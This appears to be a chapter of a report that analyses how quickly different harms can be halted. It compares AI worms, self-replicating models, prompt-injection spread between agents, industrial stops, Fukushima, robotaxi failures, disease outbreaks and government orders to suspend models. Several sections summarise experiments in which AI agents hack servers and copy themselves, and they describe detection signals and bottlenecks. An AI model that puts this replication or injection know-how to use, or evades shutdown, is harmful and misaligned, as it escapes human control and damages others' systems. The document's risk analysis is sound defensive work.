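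Six years after the coalition took over the domains, Hadi Asghari and colleagues at Delft University of Technology found that Conficker still infected nearly a million machines and that national cleanup campaigns had had no visible effect. Each machine's owner would have had to notice the infection and care enough to remove it. By then Conficker did little harm, much like the nuisance program on home routers described earlier.

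### Published model weights

"Copying" in AI can mean several things, and who can act to stop the harm depends on which kind has occurred. The simplest kind is publishing a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

Nobody can take back a model's weights once people have downloaded them. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of LLaMA with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to take the files down, but each website could delete only its own copy.

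OpenAI can halt jobs on its own machines in seconds, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't stop the copies that other people run on their own computers. Safety training doesn't make up for this loss of control, because anyone who has the weights can undo it with further training, as Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*.

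However, weights do nothing until someone runs them, so a harm starts with a particular use, which other people may be able to stop. A bank can freeze a fraudster's account whether the fraudster's emails came from a published model or a commercial one. But nobody can take a published model away from the next fraudster. A rater should give the individual fraud and the model's continued availability separate entries, since "fraud with published models" could otherwise mean either. Publication also helps the people who respond to harms, as it did when Hugging Face investigated its July intrusion.

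### Instructions that spread between agents

Malicious text can also spread among AI agents without the models themselves being copied. Suppose an agent at an accounting firm reads a shared document that tells it to add the same text to every document it edits. Other firms' agents read those documents and do the same. Researchers demonstrated this kind of worm against AI email assistants in 2024. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) extends the analysis to agents that keep permanent workspaces, load saved files into their context and talk to one another over shared channels. Such a worm doesn't need an ordinary software bug, because it relies on agents reading text and acting on it.

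This kind of worm is probably the easiest AI case to stop. If the agents all use one company's model, the company can suspend them or block the text for all of them at once, and the owner of a shared channel can close it. The doubling time depends on how often agents read what others have written. If each infected agent passes the text to one new agent an hour and the company takes four hours to respond, the number of infected agents grows 16-fold.

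Removing every copy of a self-copying text is harder than suspending the agents that spread it. A copy may sit in an agent's memory or in an old spreadsheet that no agent opens until the end of the quarter. If the text has spread to agents running on several companies' models, no single company can suspend them all. A rater should therefore estimate separately how long it would take to suspend the agents and how long it would take to clean everything they read.

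### Models that copy themselves

An AI system that breaks into another machine and installs its own model there is a computer worm that can reason. In 2024 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described a threat it called rogue replication, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. RepliBench (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, divides the ability to replicate into obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights, installing them on other computers and keeping them running there for long periods. It contains 86 tasks in 20 families. The five leading models tested posed no credible threat at the time, but they succeeded at many of the skills involved and were improving quickly. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of the 20 families when given ten attempts at each task.

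RepliBench tested the parts separately, so it didn't show whether a model could combine them. In May 2026 Air and colleagues, of Palisade Research, showed that some models could. They instructed an agent to break into a server, install a working model there and, in some runs, start the new copy on the next server. Qwen3.6-27B, a published model that runs on one data-centre graphics chip, produced a working copy in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, though it installed a Qwen model because it had no access to its own weights. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 6%.

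In the most striking run, Qwen3.6-27B started on one machine and copied itself to three more in turn, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. That is about 54 minutes per copy, but it isn't a doubling time, because each copy attacked only one further machine. If every copy instead keeps making attempts that take time *t* and succeed with probability *s*, the number of copies grows by a factor of 1 + *s* per round, and

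*d* = *t* × ln 2 / ln(1 + *s*)

If each copy makes one attempt an hour and 33% succeed, the number of copies doubles every 2.4 hours. At 6%, the success rate that Air and colleagues found on the third step of another chain, it doubles about every 12 hours. Even at that slower rate, the number would double 22 times in 11 days, Mandiant's median detection time, and grow by a factor of about four million. The number of suitable targets would limit the spread long before that.

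Suitable targets may be scarce. Air and colleagues told the agent which server to attack, and each server had one easily exploited flaw, no defences and enough graphics memory to run the model. They think finding such servers on the open internet is probably the main bottleneck.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested part of what Palisade had left out. In each of 15 runs, they released a worm with a published model into an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices, and left it to find its own targets for seven days. On average, the worm gained control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20. It started from a single machine, so its average doubling time was about 38 hours, though this would probably be shorter in a larger network where targets didn't run out. The researchers had put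 common weaknesses on every machine, which made the spread easier than in a well-kept network. They had also left out features that would have made the worm harder to detect.

Patching one flaw stopped earlier worms because each carried a fixed set of attacks. Guan and colleagues' worm devised an attack for each target. By reading published warnings, it also exploited three flaws that became public only after its model was trained. The kind of filter that gave responders two hours in the Code-Red simulation is also less effective against such a worm, because its copies don't all send the same code. Responders may have to rely on blocking machines one by one, the measure with the 20-minute limit.

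The worm was vulnerable because its model ran only on captured machines with graphics chips, and the smaller devices had to send their queries to those machines. Guan and colleagues rightly say that removing any single machine would not halt it. But a defender who isolated all the machines with graphics chips would leave the other devices without a model, and a company has far fewer such machines than printers and cameras.

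AI models may soon be able to copy themselves onto small devices without help from a datacenter. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report Anthropic's tests of small models on cheap devices such as television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the usual rate, and think worms that carry their own small models could be possible soon after.

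They expect such a worm to be slow, taking days to double. If it doubles every three days, an 11-day delay allows only 13-fold growth, which is mild compared with Slammer. However, someone has to notice the infection before they can respond. A company has staff who watch its servers, but someone with an infected television box will probably never know, as with most of Conficker's victims.

The worms in the Palisade and Toronto experiments replicated by copying the file of weights. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) finds that it is technically and economically infeasible for now for a large language model to replicate by training a new model on its own output. Copying the file takes far less computing, so this finding doesn't contradict the experiments. Hintze's results are more relevant to whether a population of models could evolve to get past defences. Small models did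 adapt under selection, but selection also lowered their mutation rates, and a model can reduce its own rate to zero, which may limit its evolution.

None of these experiments shows that a model would start copying itself unprompted. According to Air and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute saw success on its replication tests rise from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 but observed no spontaneous attempts. Whether a model needs prompting affects how likely an outbreak is more than how hard it is to stop, because a worm will spread in the same way if a criminal supplies the instruction. GovAI surveyed experts for *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. Their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled under the assumption that the ability to self-replicate became widely available, though the sample was small.

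### Cutting off computing power, money and hosts

One reason to expect that a self-copying AI could be stopped is that each copy needs so much data and computing power. The Slammer worm was 376 bytes and fitted into a single packet of data. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's experiments is about 119 gigabytes, some 300 million times as large, and takes around 16 minutes to send over a one-gigabit connection even at full speed. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts argue that moving so much data through a monitored network would attract attention. One of them, Watkins, adds that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos couldn't feasibly replicate at present because it requires too many resources.

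Responders can also exploit an AI worm's need for money. Renting hardware for the smaller Qwen models costs $1 to $2 an hour, so a thousand rented copies would cost roughly $0.7 million to $1.4 million a month. A worm that rents its hardware needs cloud accounts and a source of income. Companies and banks can shut down both, and each closure removes many copies at once.

A worm that steals its computing power pays nothing for a new copy, so freezing bank accounts has no effect on it. It still needs host machines, and the owner of each machine can disconnect it, but only after noticing the worm. Air and colleagues list signs to look for, such as large file transfers and unusual activity on graphics chips, but acknowledge that companies that work with AI see both every day.

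The argument from size is sound for the largest models but gets weaker each year for smaller ones. The most capable model of 2026 may be too big to spread, but a worm needs only a model good enough to find the next machine. Small published models have reached that level on easy targets, and Zhou and Freeman's results suggest that the hardware such a worm needs is becoming ordinary.

### RAND's options for the worst case

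*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, examines three measures governments might still try if an AI system spread across the world and threatened people on a large scale. Vermeer chose measures that could have global reach and that the United States might be able to take quickly on its own.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to damage electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail, because buildings weaken the pulse, and data centres may be among the better-protected ones. The pulse might damage the power grid that people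 depend on more than it damages the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent but hard. One way is to withdraw the routes that large network operators announce to one another, which would require control of nearly all of those operators, most of them probably outside the United States. Another is to disable the root servers of the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses. Vermeer considers this more tractable because twelve organisations run these servers and nine have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, as stored copies expired. However, an AI system could use numerical addresses directly, so the shutdown might barely affect it.

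The internet has more than a thousand exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, so physically disconnecting all of them in any useful time is impossible. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges along with key cables might disrupt most traffic. Each of these measures would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every machine, and organise that without the internet.

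The third option is to release other AI tools, either to compete with the rogue system for computing power or to find and delete it. Vermeer regards both as speculative and warns that people could lose control of these tools too. A modest precedent is Welchia, a worm released in August 2003 that deleted another worm, Blaster, and installed the missing patch. Welchia generated so much traffic that it also disrupted networks.

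Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. His assessment is preliminary and covers only the extreme case. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre or isolating part of a network, which he thinks would often be better when responders can identify specific targets. His paper is therefore not evidence that nobody could stop an ordinary AI worm in its first week.

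Choosing a response takes time, even when a workable one exists. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants played senior US officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, a key need was to work out who or what was behind the attack. Officials who suspect a foreign state will respond differently from officials who suspect a runaway program, and the copies keep spreading while they find out. Identifying the source of the Hugging Face breach took days.

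### When a rater can't assume a stop

Responders can end an outbreak before it runs out of targets by removing copies faster than they multiply, or by cutting off something all the copies depend on. When responders can do neither, the assumption that the harm can be stopped fails.

Removing copies stops the spread only if the average copy makes less than one new copy before someone removes it. Suppose a worm on home devices copies itself every three days and stays on each device for a month. Each copy makes about ten more, so the outbreak keeps growing even if owners clean thousands of devices a day. To reverse the growth, they would have to clean each device within three days of its infection. Owners acting one at a time won't do that, but a manufacturer might if it can update all its devices overnight.

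Whether a shared dependency helps depends on who can reach it:

| Outbreak | What the copies depend on | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | One domain name staying unregistered | Anyone, for about $11 |
| Instructions that spread among one company's agents | The company's model | The company |
| The test worm of Guan and colleagues | Captured machines with graphics chips | The owners of those machines |
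| A worm that carries a small model between home devices | Internet connections | Internet providers, at great cost to their customers |

The last row shows how a stop can be technically possible and still fail in practice. Providers could disconnect every home with an infected device, but many of those homes rely on the connection for work, payments and emergency calls. Vermeer's options have the same problem on a far larger scale. Nobody is likely to order a disconnection until the worm is doing more harm than the disconnection would, and by then there may be too many copies for it to work.

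For a harm that copies itself, a rater should also record how long it takes for the number of copies to stop growing and how long it takes until the last copy is gone. The growth of the original WannaCry largely ended within a day, but variants were still halting factories more than a year later. The time until growth stops matters most if each copy does steady damage, as in a fraud, while the time until the last copy is gone matters most if one surviving copy could do great damage or restart the outbreak.

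## Stopping physical systems

The difficulty of stopping a physical system depends largely on what it does after someone cuts the power. A factory robot arm that lifts car bodies could kill someone, but anybody standing near it can halt it within a second or so by hitting a red button. Physical harms are therefore not always harder to stop than digital ones, though people often assume they are because software has an off switch and heat, poisons and moving objects do not. The Slammer worm consisted only of data, yet it spread faster than any human could respond.

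### Emergency stops and safe states

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories, which a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL lists:

- Category 0: the controls cut the power to the moving parts immediately, and the machine comes to rest in its own time.
- Category 1: the controls use power to bring the machine to a halt, then cut it.
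- Category 2: the controls bring the machine to a halt and leave the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. JVL explains that the choice depends on a risk assessment of the machine, and that the stop must override everything else the machine is doing. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, category 2 is only for changing operating modes, presumably because a machine that still has power can start moving again.

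Cutting the power at once can make a stop slower or more dangerous. Without power, a large circular saw blade may spin freely for a minute, while a powered brake could stop it in a few seconds. A scrapyard crane that holds a car with an electromagnet will drop the car if someone cuts the power. Stopping software abruptly can also cause harm. If someone kills an agent while it is moving customer records between two databases, half of the records could end up in each, so the operator may prefer to let it finish the current batch and then withdraw its access.

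Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* describes the emergency stop as a complementary measure, because it doesn't keep people away from the danger. Factories rely first on fences and sensors. ABB's *Product manual* for one of its robot controllers has separate inputs for protective stops, which a sensor can trigger when it registers that someone is present. Engineers then have to place the sensor far enough away for the robot to stop before the person reaches it. Under ISO 13855, the standard for this calculation, the minimum distance is

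distance = approach speed × stopping time + an allowance for reaching

The standard assumes that people walk at 1.6 metres a second. If the sensor and robot together take half a second to respond and stop, the sensor has to be at least 80 centimetres away, plus the allowance. If a heavier tool lengthens that time to 0.8 seconds, the distance grows to 1.28 metres. Few people who deploy AI agents could do this calculation, because they haven't measured how fast the harm happens or how long it takes to stop.

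Shutting down a factory robot works because the robot usually has a safe state, which is standing still with its brakes on and the power off. An aircraft in flight has to land to reach a safe state, and regulators allow many twin-engine airliners to fly routes that are up to three hours' flight on one engine from a suitable airport. Switching off a faulty autopilot therefore helps only if a pilot can take over. When a system cannot reach a safe state quickly, the responder has to replace the source of the harm with something else that can run the system, and a rating should specify that replacement.

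### Heat after the shutdown at Fukushima

The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan began with an almost perfect shutdown. When an earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011, sensors detected the shaking and the three operating reactors shut down automatically. All the control rods in Unit 1 were in place by 14:47, according to plant records from the operator, TEPCO. The rods ended the chain reaction that produces most of a reactor's heat.

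However, the products of that reaction are radioactive and give off heat as they decay. A week after the earthquake, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology published estimates of this decay heat in KIT's *Erklärung der Nachzerfallswärme eines Kernreaktors* (2011):

| Time since shutdown | Share of full thermal power | Heat in each of Units 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6% | 157 megawatts |
| 1 minute | 3.2% | 76 megawatts |
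| 44 minutes | 1.4% | 33 megawatts |
| 5 hours | 0.9% | 22 megawatts |
| 29 hours | 0.65% | 16 megawatts |
| 1 year | 0.2% | 5 megawatts |

22 megawatts of heat can boil away about 35 tonnes of water an hour. The heat halved in the first minute, but the decline then slowed, and the drop from 16 megawatts to 5 took most of the following year. *Behavior of Spent LWR Fuel Decay Heat* (Yoshida, 2021) gives a faster decline, to a hundredth of the initial heat in four months, compared with about a twenty-fifth in KIT's estimate. By either estimate, people had to keep cooling the fuel for months after a shutdown that took about a minute.

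Cooling needed electricity. The earthquake cut the plant's outside supply, and emergency diesel generators started as intended. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami flooded most of the generators and many of the batteries. By then the heat had fallen to about a fifth of its initial level, so the generators had powered the cooling while the heat was greatest.

The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, describes two further stops that made matters worse. Just before the tsunami, Unit 1's operators followed the correct procedure and paused a system that was cooling the reactor too fast. After the power failed, they couldn't restart it, and the core began to heat up. Two days later, Unit 3's operators switched off an emergency pump because they feared it would break and release radioactive steam. They expected a fire pump to take over, but the pressure in the reactor rose too high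 for it to inject water, and the emergency pump would not restart. Each decision was reasonable for the component concerned, but the reactor needed that component to keep it cool.

The first explosion came at 15:36 on 12 March, almost 25 hours after the reactors had shut down. On the evening of the 11th, the government had ordered people within 3 kilometres of the plant to leave, and within 21 hours it widened the zone to 10 and then 20 kilometres. Nearly 15 years later, TEPCO's *Progress Status and Future Challenges of the Mid-and-Long-Term Roadmap toward Decommissioning* (2026) still reports on preparations to remove fuel from Units 1 and 2.

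A harm can last this long without being large on every measure. The IAEA found that the public's radiation doses were generally low, and it agreed with a UN scientific committee that a discernible rise in radiation-related disease among the public was unlikely. The committee considered the effects on mental and social well-being the most important harm to health. Those effects came from the earthquake and tsunami as well as the reactor accident.

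### Driverless cars that stop and start

Whether a driverless car in traffic should stand still or move can depend on the situation. In San Francisco, a car moved in October 2023 when it should have stayed still, and in December 2025 many cars failed to move when they should have.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the 2023 case from two reports that the robotaxi company Cruise had commissioned. On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The Cruise car hit her at about 30 kilometres an hour, and the rest took less than nine seconds:

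| Seconds after the impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | A front wheel runs over the pedestrian, who ends up under the car |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already pulling over |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres |

The car's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which pulling over would often be sensible. The car was pulling over to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable, stopped position that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite its name, the condition doesn't guarantee minimal risk. The car might have dragged the pedestrian as far as 30 metres if it hadn't detected a slipping wheel and stopped.

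The first halt resembled a category 2 stop, because the power stayed on and the software could move the car again. It lasted a twentieth of a second, too short for the remote staff to intervene. Koopman suggests that a car wait briefly for remote help after any collision. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* likewise identifies the defect as a car that might try to pull over after a collision when it should remain stationary. ISO 26262 counts people's reactions when it rates controllability, but no one was at the wheel to react.

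Koopman thinks Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because critics had attacked the company over robotaxis that blocked traffic. A blackout two years later showed that the critics had a point. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes. The company eventually suspended its service and told the cars to pull over and park.

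Waymo's cars could handle a dark traffic light by treating it as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. But according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car would sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that its plan was safe. The blackout caused so many of these requests at once that a backlog formed.

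A queue for remote help can grow quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 50 requests a minute and 80 arrive. The queue grows by 30 a minute, so after 20 minutes 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 12 minutes. At 40 requests a minute there would be hardly any queue. Waymo's real figures are unknown, since its representatives declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has for each car. A stopped car may also block others, which then need help. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking one another, and argues that stopping in a live traffic lane shouldn't count as a minimal risk condition.

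San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled during the December power outage. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports Waymo data on nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or longer, so the SFCTA figure may count some cars twice. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Robotaxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the outage. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that, in at least one case, emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold before reaching Waymo.

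Waymo has since added a way to send instructions to the whole fleet during a blackout, so that cars can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without requesting help. That should shorten the queue of requests in another power cut, but cars can also get stuck for other reasons. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes how robotaxis idling in holiday traffic in July 2026 ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours.

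A company can stop a self-driving car much more easily before it sets out than once it is on the road. In November 2026, after a ban in California (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), Waymo paused freeway driving throughout the United States but could keep its cars on ordinary streets. Halting a car in the middle lane of a freeway would have been far more dangerous.

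### Offices and industrial plants

Disconnecting a suspicious computer can be dangerous in a plant where computers run machinery. In an office, this is a routine step that interrupts the user's work for an afternoon and is easily reversed if the alarm was false. But suppose a waterworks discovers malicious software on the computer that controls its chlorine pump, and a responder disconnects that computer. The pump may keep its last setting. If demand for water falls overnight, the same amount of chlorine goes into less water, and nobody in the control room can see or correct it.

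Engineers use the term "operational technology" for computers that control physical processes. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) is separate from its general incident guidance because these systems have their own requirements for performance, reliability and safety. A responder has to know what a machine is doing before disconnecting it, and must often first bring the process to a safe state or have staff run it by hand. This investigation, which an office team can leave until after containment, therefore adds to the decision time.

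Sometimes it is better to accept more harm from the intruder in return for a gentler shutdown. Let *r* be the harm per hour while the affected system keeps running, *s* the extra hours that a controlled shutdown takes, and *A* and *B* the damage done by an abrupt and a controlled shutdown. An abrupt stop is better if

*r* × *s* > *A* − *B*

Suppose an intruder in a glassworks is spoiling €50,000 of glass an hour. Cutting off the controls at once would let the molten glass harden and wreck the furnace, at a cost of €8 million. Draining the furnace first takes 20 hours and costs €1 million in lost production. The intruder would do another €1 million of damage in that time, far less than the €7 million saved by draining. Cutting off the controls at once would be the better choice if the intruder could also make the furnace burst and kill someone.

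Shutting down machinery can do physical harm even when the intruder never reaches it. In May 2021 criminals encrypted computers on the business network of Colonial Pipeline, which carried almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. As a precaution, the company shut the pipeline down for five days, and petrol stations in several states ran dry. Norsk Hydro, an aluminium producer, had a better option in a similar attack in 2019. It disconnected its plants from the network and kept much of its production going by hand.

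AI could make that option harder to use. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The water companies imagined earlier, whose last capable engineers retire, are an extreme example. The agencies also recommend that plants be able to return any process run with AI to ordinary automation or manual control, and that they limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They say language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions in a plant.

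Several of the recommendations would make an AI system easier to halt, though the agencies present them mainly as ways to make it safer and more secure. One is to send data out of the plant's network to the AI without giving the AI lasting access to that network. If the AI misbehaves, staff can then ignore it or switch it off while the pumps keep running. Another is to agree with suppliers on when the operator can disable AI features built into equipment. Without such an agreement, a plant that buys a "smart" valve controller may be unable to turn off the AI without turning off the whole controller.

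How hard an AI system is to halt also depends on where a plant uses it. The agencies say that companies typically use language models in their business networks, for tasks like planning and analysis, and simpler predictive models closer to the machinery. A responder can switch off a planning assistant much as they would in any office, but a model that helps balance loads on a power line needs a replacement ready to take over immediately. The guidance doesn't report how many plants have such a replacement or have practised using it, so a rater would have to ask each plant.

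### Disease outbreaks

The harm from an infectious disease is hard to stop because the pathogen copies itself from host to host, like a computer worm, and because people already infected may remain ill for weeks after the last transmission.

As with a worm, an outbreak shrinks only if each case leads, on average, to fewer than one more. If the average infected person would infect *R* others without any measures, officials have to prevent more than

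1 − 1/*R*

of the infections that would otherwise occur. For a disease with an *R* of 3, that is two-thirds. For measles, whose *R* is often put at around 15, it is 93%.

Diseases spread slowly compared with software. Early in 2020, Covid-19 cases doubled about every three days in many countries, while the Slammer worm at first doubled some 30,000 times as fast. But officials learn of infections late. If nine days pass between infection and a test result, and infections double every three days, eight times as many people have been infected as the latest results show. Even if officials stopped all new infections at once, the number of confirmed cases would keep rising for nine days.

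How easily officials can stop an outbreak depends on features that have little to do with how many people it could kill. Health workers ended the 2003 SARS outbreak within months and without a vaccine, largely because patients were most infectious after they had become visibly ill and could be isolated. People with Covid-19 often passed it on before they had symptoms, so isolating the sick was not enough. Governments also restricted contact between healthy people, which was very disruptive, as disconnecting every home from the internet to stop a worm would be.

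A cure or vaccine takes longer to deliver than a software update, because health workers have to reach people one at a time. It also has to be developed first, which took most of a year even for the unusually fast Covid-19 vaccines. But disease is easier to stop in one way, because most people's immune systems clear an infection such as influenza within a week or two, while a worm like Conficker can stay on neglected computers for years.

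### Digital and physical cases compared

| Case | Type | Halting the source | Run-on | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital's faulty trading | Digital | Easy, once staff chose the right system | Short | Hard: most of the losses stood |
| The hospital's leaked psychiatric records | Digital | Easy | Indefinite: strangers can keep sharing the file | Impossible |
| CrowdStrike's faulty update | Digital | Fairly easy: 78 minutes | Days | Mostly possible |
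| Slammer | Digital | Impossible in time | Short on each machine after a restart | Mostly easy |
| A factory robot that hits a worker | Physical | Easy | About a second | Depends on the injury |
| The Cruise collision | Physical | The car stopped, then moved again | Until rescuers freed the pedestrian | Only partly possible |
| Waymo's stalled cars | Physical | The cars had already stopped | Up to hours | Easy for traffic, but not for a patient whose ambulance is late |
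| Fukushima | Physical | Easy: about a minute | Months or years of decay heat | Decades of work |
| A disease outbreak | Physical | Hard | Weeks or longer | Impossible for those who die |

The nine cases refute the simple rule, because both types include sources that are easy to halt and sources that are hard to halt, and both include short and long run-on. Knowing only that a harm is physical is therefore not enough to tell whether stopping it would take a second or a year. With only nine chosen cases, we can't tell how common each combination is.

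The labels do help to predict how hard a harm is to repair, whether stopping it takes someone on the spot, and how fast it happens. Physical harms tend to be harder to repair because they more often injure people, and a death cannot be undone. A physical stop is also more likely to need someone on the spot, as with the 63 retrievals in San Francisco, though the CrowdStrike outage showed that a digital stop may need this too. Physical harms also tend to happen more slowly, because cars, furnaces and viruses take time to move, heat up or incubate, while software can act on thousands of machines in the same second.

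Many AI harms are both digital and physical. If an AI agent controls a chemical reactor, an operator may be able to halt the agent in a second, but the reactor may need a day to cool. A rater who files the case under "digital" will probably record a stopping time of one second, and one who files it under "physical" may assume that nothing can be done quickly. It is more useful to ask whether the harm copies itself, how much heat or motion remains after the halt, whether the system has a safe state, and who can run the system until it reaches that state than to pick a category.

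## Stops that exist but are not used

Internet providers could disconnect every home that a computer worm has infected, but they might refuse. Raters can count on such a stop only if a responder is able, authorized and willing to use it.

Ability is the easiest of these to test. The rater should ask when the responder last used this stop on this system, and what else it shut down. A switch can fail, as OpenAI's automatic shutdown did in September 2026. It can also shut down more than it needs to. If a bank can halt a faulty loan agent only by taking its whole website offline, it can stop the agent but will probably be slow to do so.

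### The order against Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both had the same underlying capabilities, but Fable had more safeguards and was for general use, while only selected organisations could use Mythos. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get round their safeguards.

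The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, describes a script that tried to access Fable once a minute and lost access at 9:59 p.m., about four and a half hours after the order arrived.

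Anthropic had been able to withdraw Fable all along but had not wanted to. Bove cites a report that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to do so voluntarily. Anthropic said in its statement that the jailbreak it had seen uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

It is less clear whether the department was entitled to give the order. The department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's two legal grounds as a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule about exports that might end up with foreign military intelligence.

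Someone who sends a prompt to a model and reads the reply may not have received an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's own export bureau treated remote access to software as outside its rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user never sees the model's weights or source code, and concludes that the order's legal backing is novel and uncertain. The department might reply that a rival could collect enough answers to train a similar model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

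A customer sued on 23 June, but by then the models had been off for 11 days. Doubtful authority can evidently be enough to stop a model quickly if the company complies first and argues later. It is a weaker basis for a stop that must last for months, because a court may lift the stop.

This one lasted 19 days. On 26 June the department let a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable. The company said it would give federal authorities future models to test before release.

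The order was fast partly because few people had to agree to it. S&P Global (2026) reports that the official in charge of export controls told Congress that such letters need no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Skipping that approval also makes the power easier to misuse. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an arbitrary licensing system that acts after the fact, and suggests that the administration was pursuing a feud with Anthropic. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a statutory process with clear rules.

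### Recall powers in the European Union

Under the AI Act, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it (European Commission, *Article 93*). A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission will probably take much longer than four and a half hours to get a model withdrawn. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) explains that officials first request documents, then evaluate the model, and only then request measures. They may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The dialogue is optional, so officials could move faster in an emergency.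 But the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal talks about compliance the "first tool of choice", and Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and short of resources.

To test entitlement, a rater should find the law or contract that gives the responder authority, list everyone who must agree first, and check that the authority covers the source of the harm. A power to recall products could easily fail the last check. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mainly on research models that OpenAI had not released, so there was nothing on the market to recall.

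Two members of the US House of Representatives proposed a broader power on 23 July, a few days after OpenAI disclosed its part in that breach. Their AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The law would establish who may give the order, but officials would still have to decide to give it.

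### What a responder stands to lose

Willingness depends on how much of the harm the responder would bear. Let *H* be the harm that a stop would avert, *a* the share of it that falls on the responder, and *C* the cost of the stop to the responder. A responder who considers only its own losses will stop if

*a* × *H* > *C*

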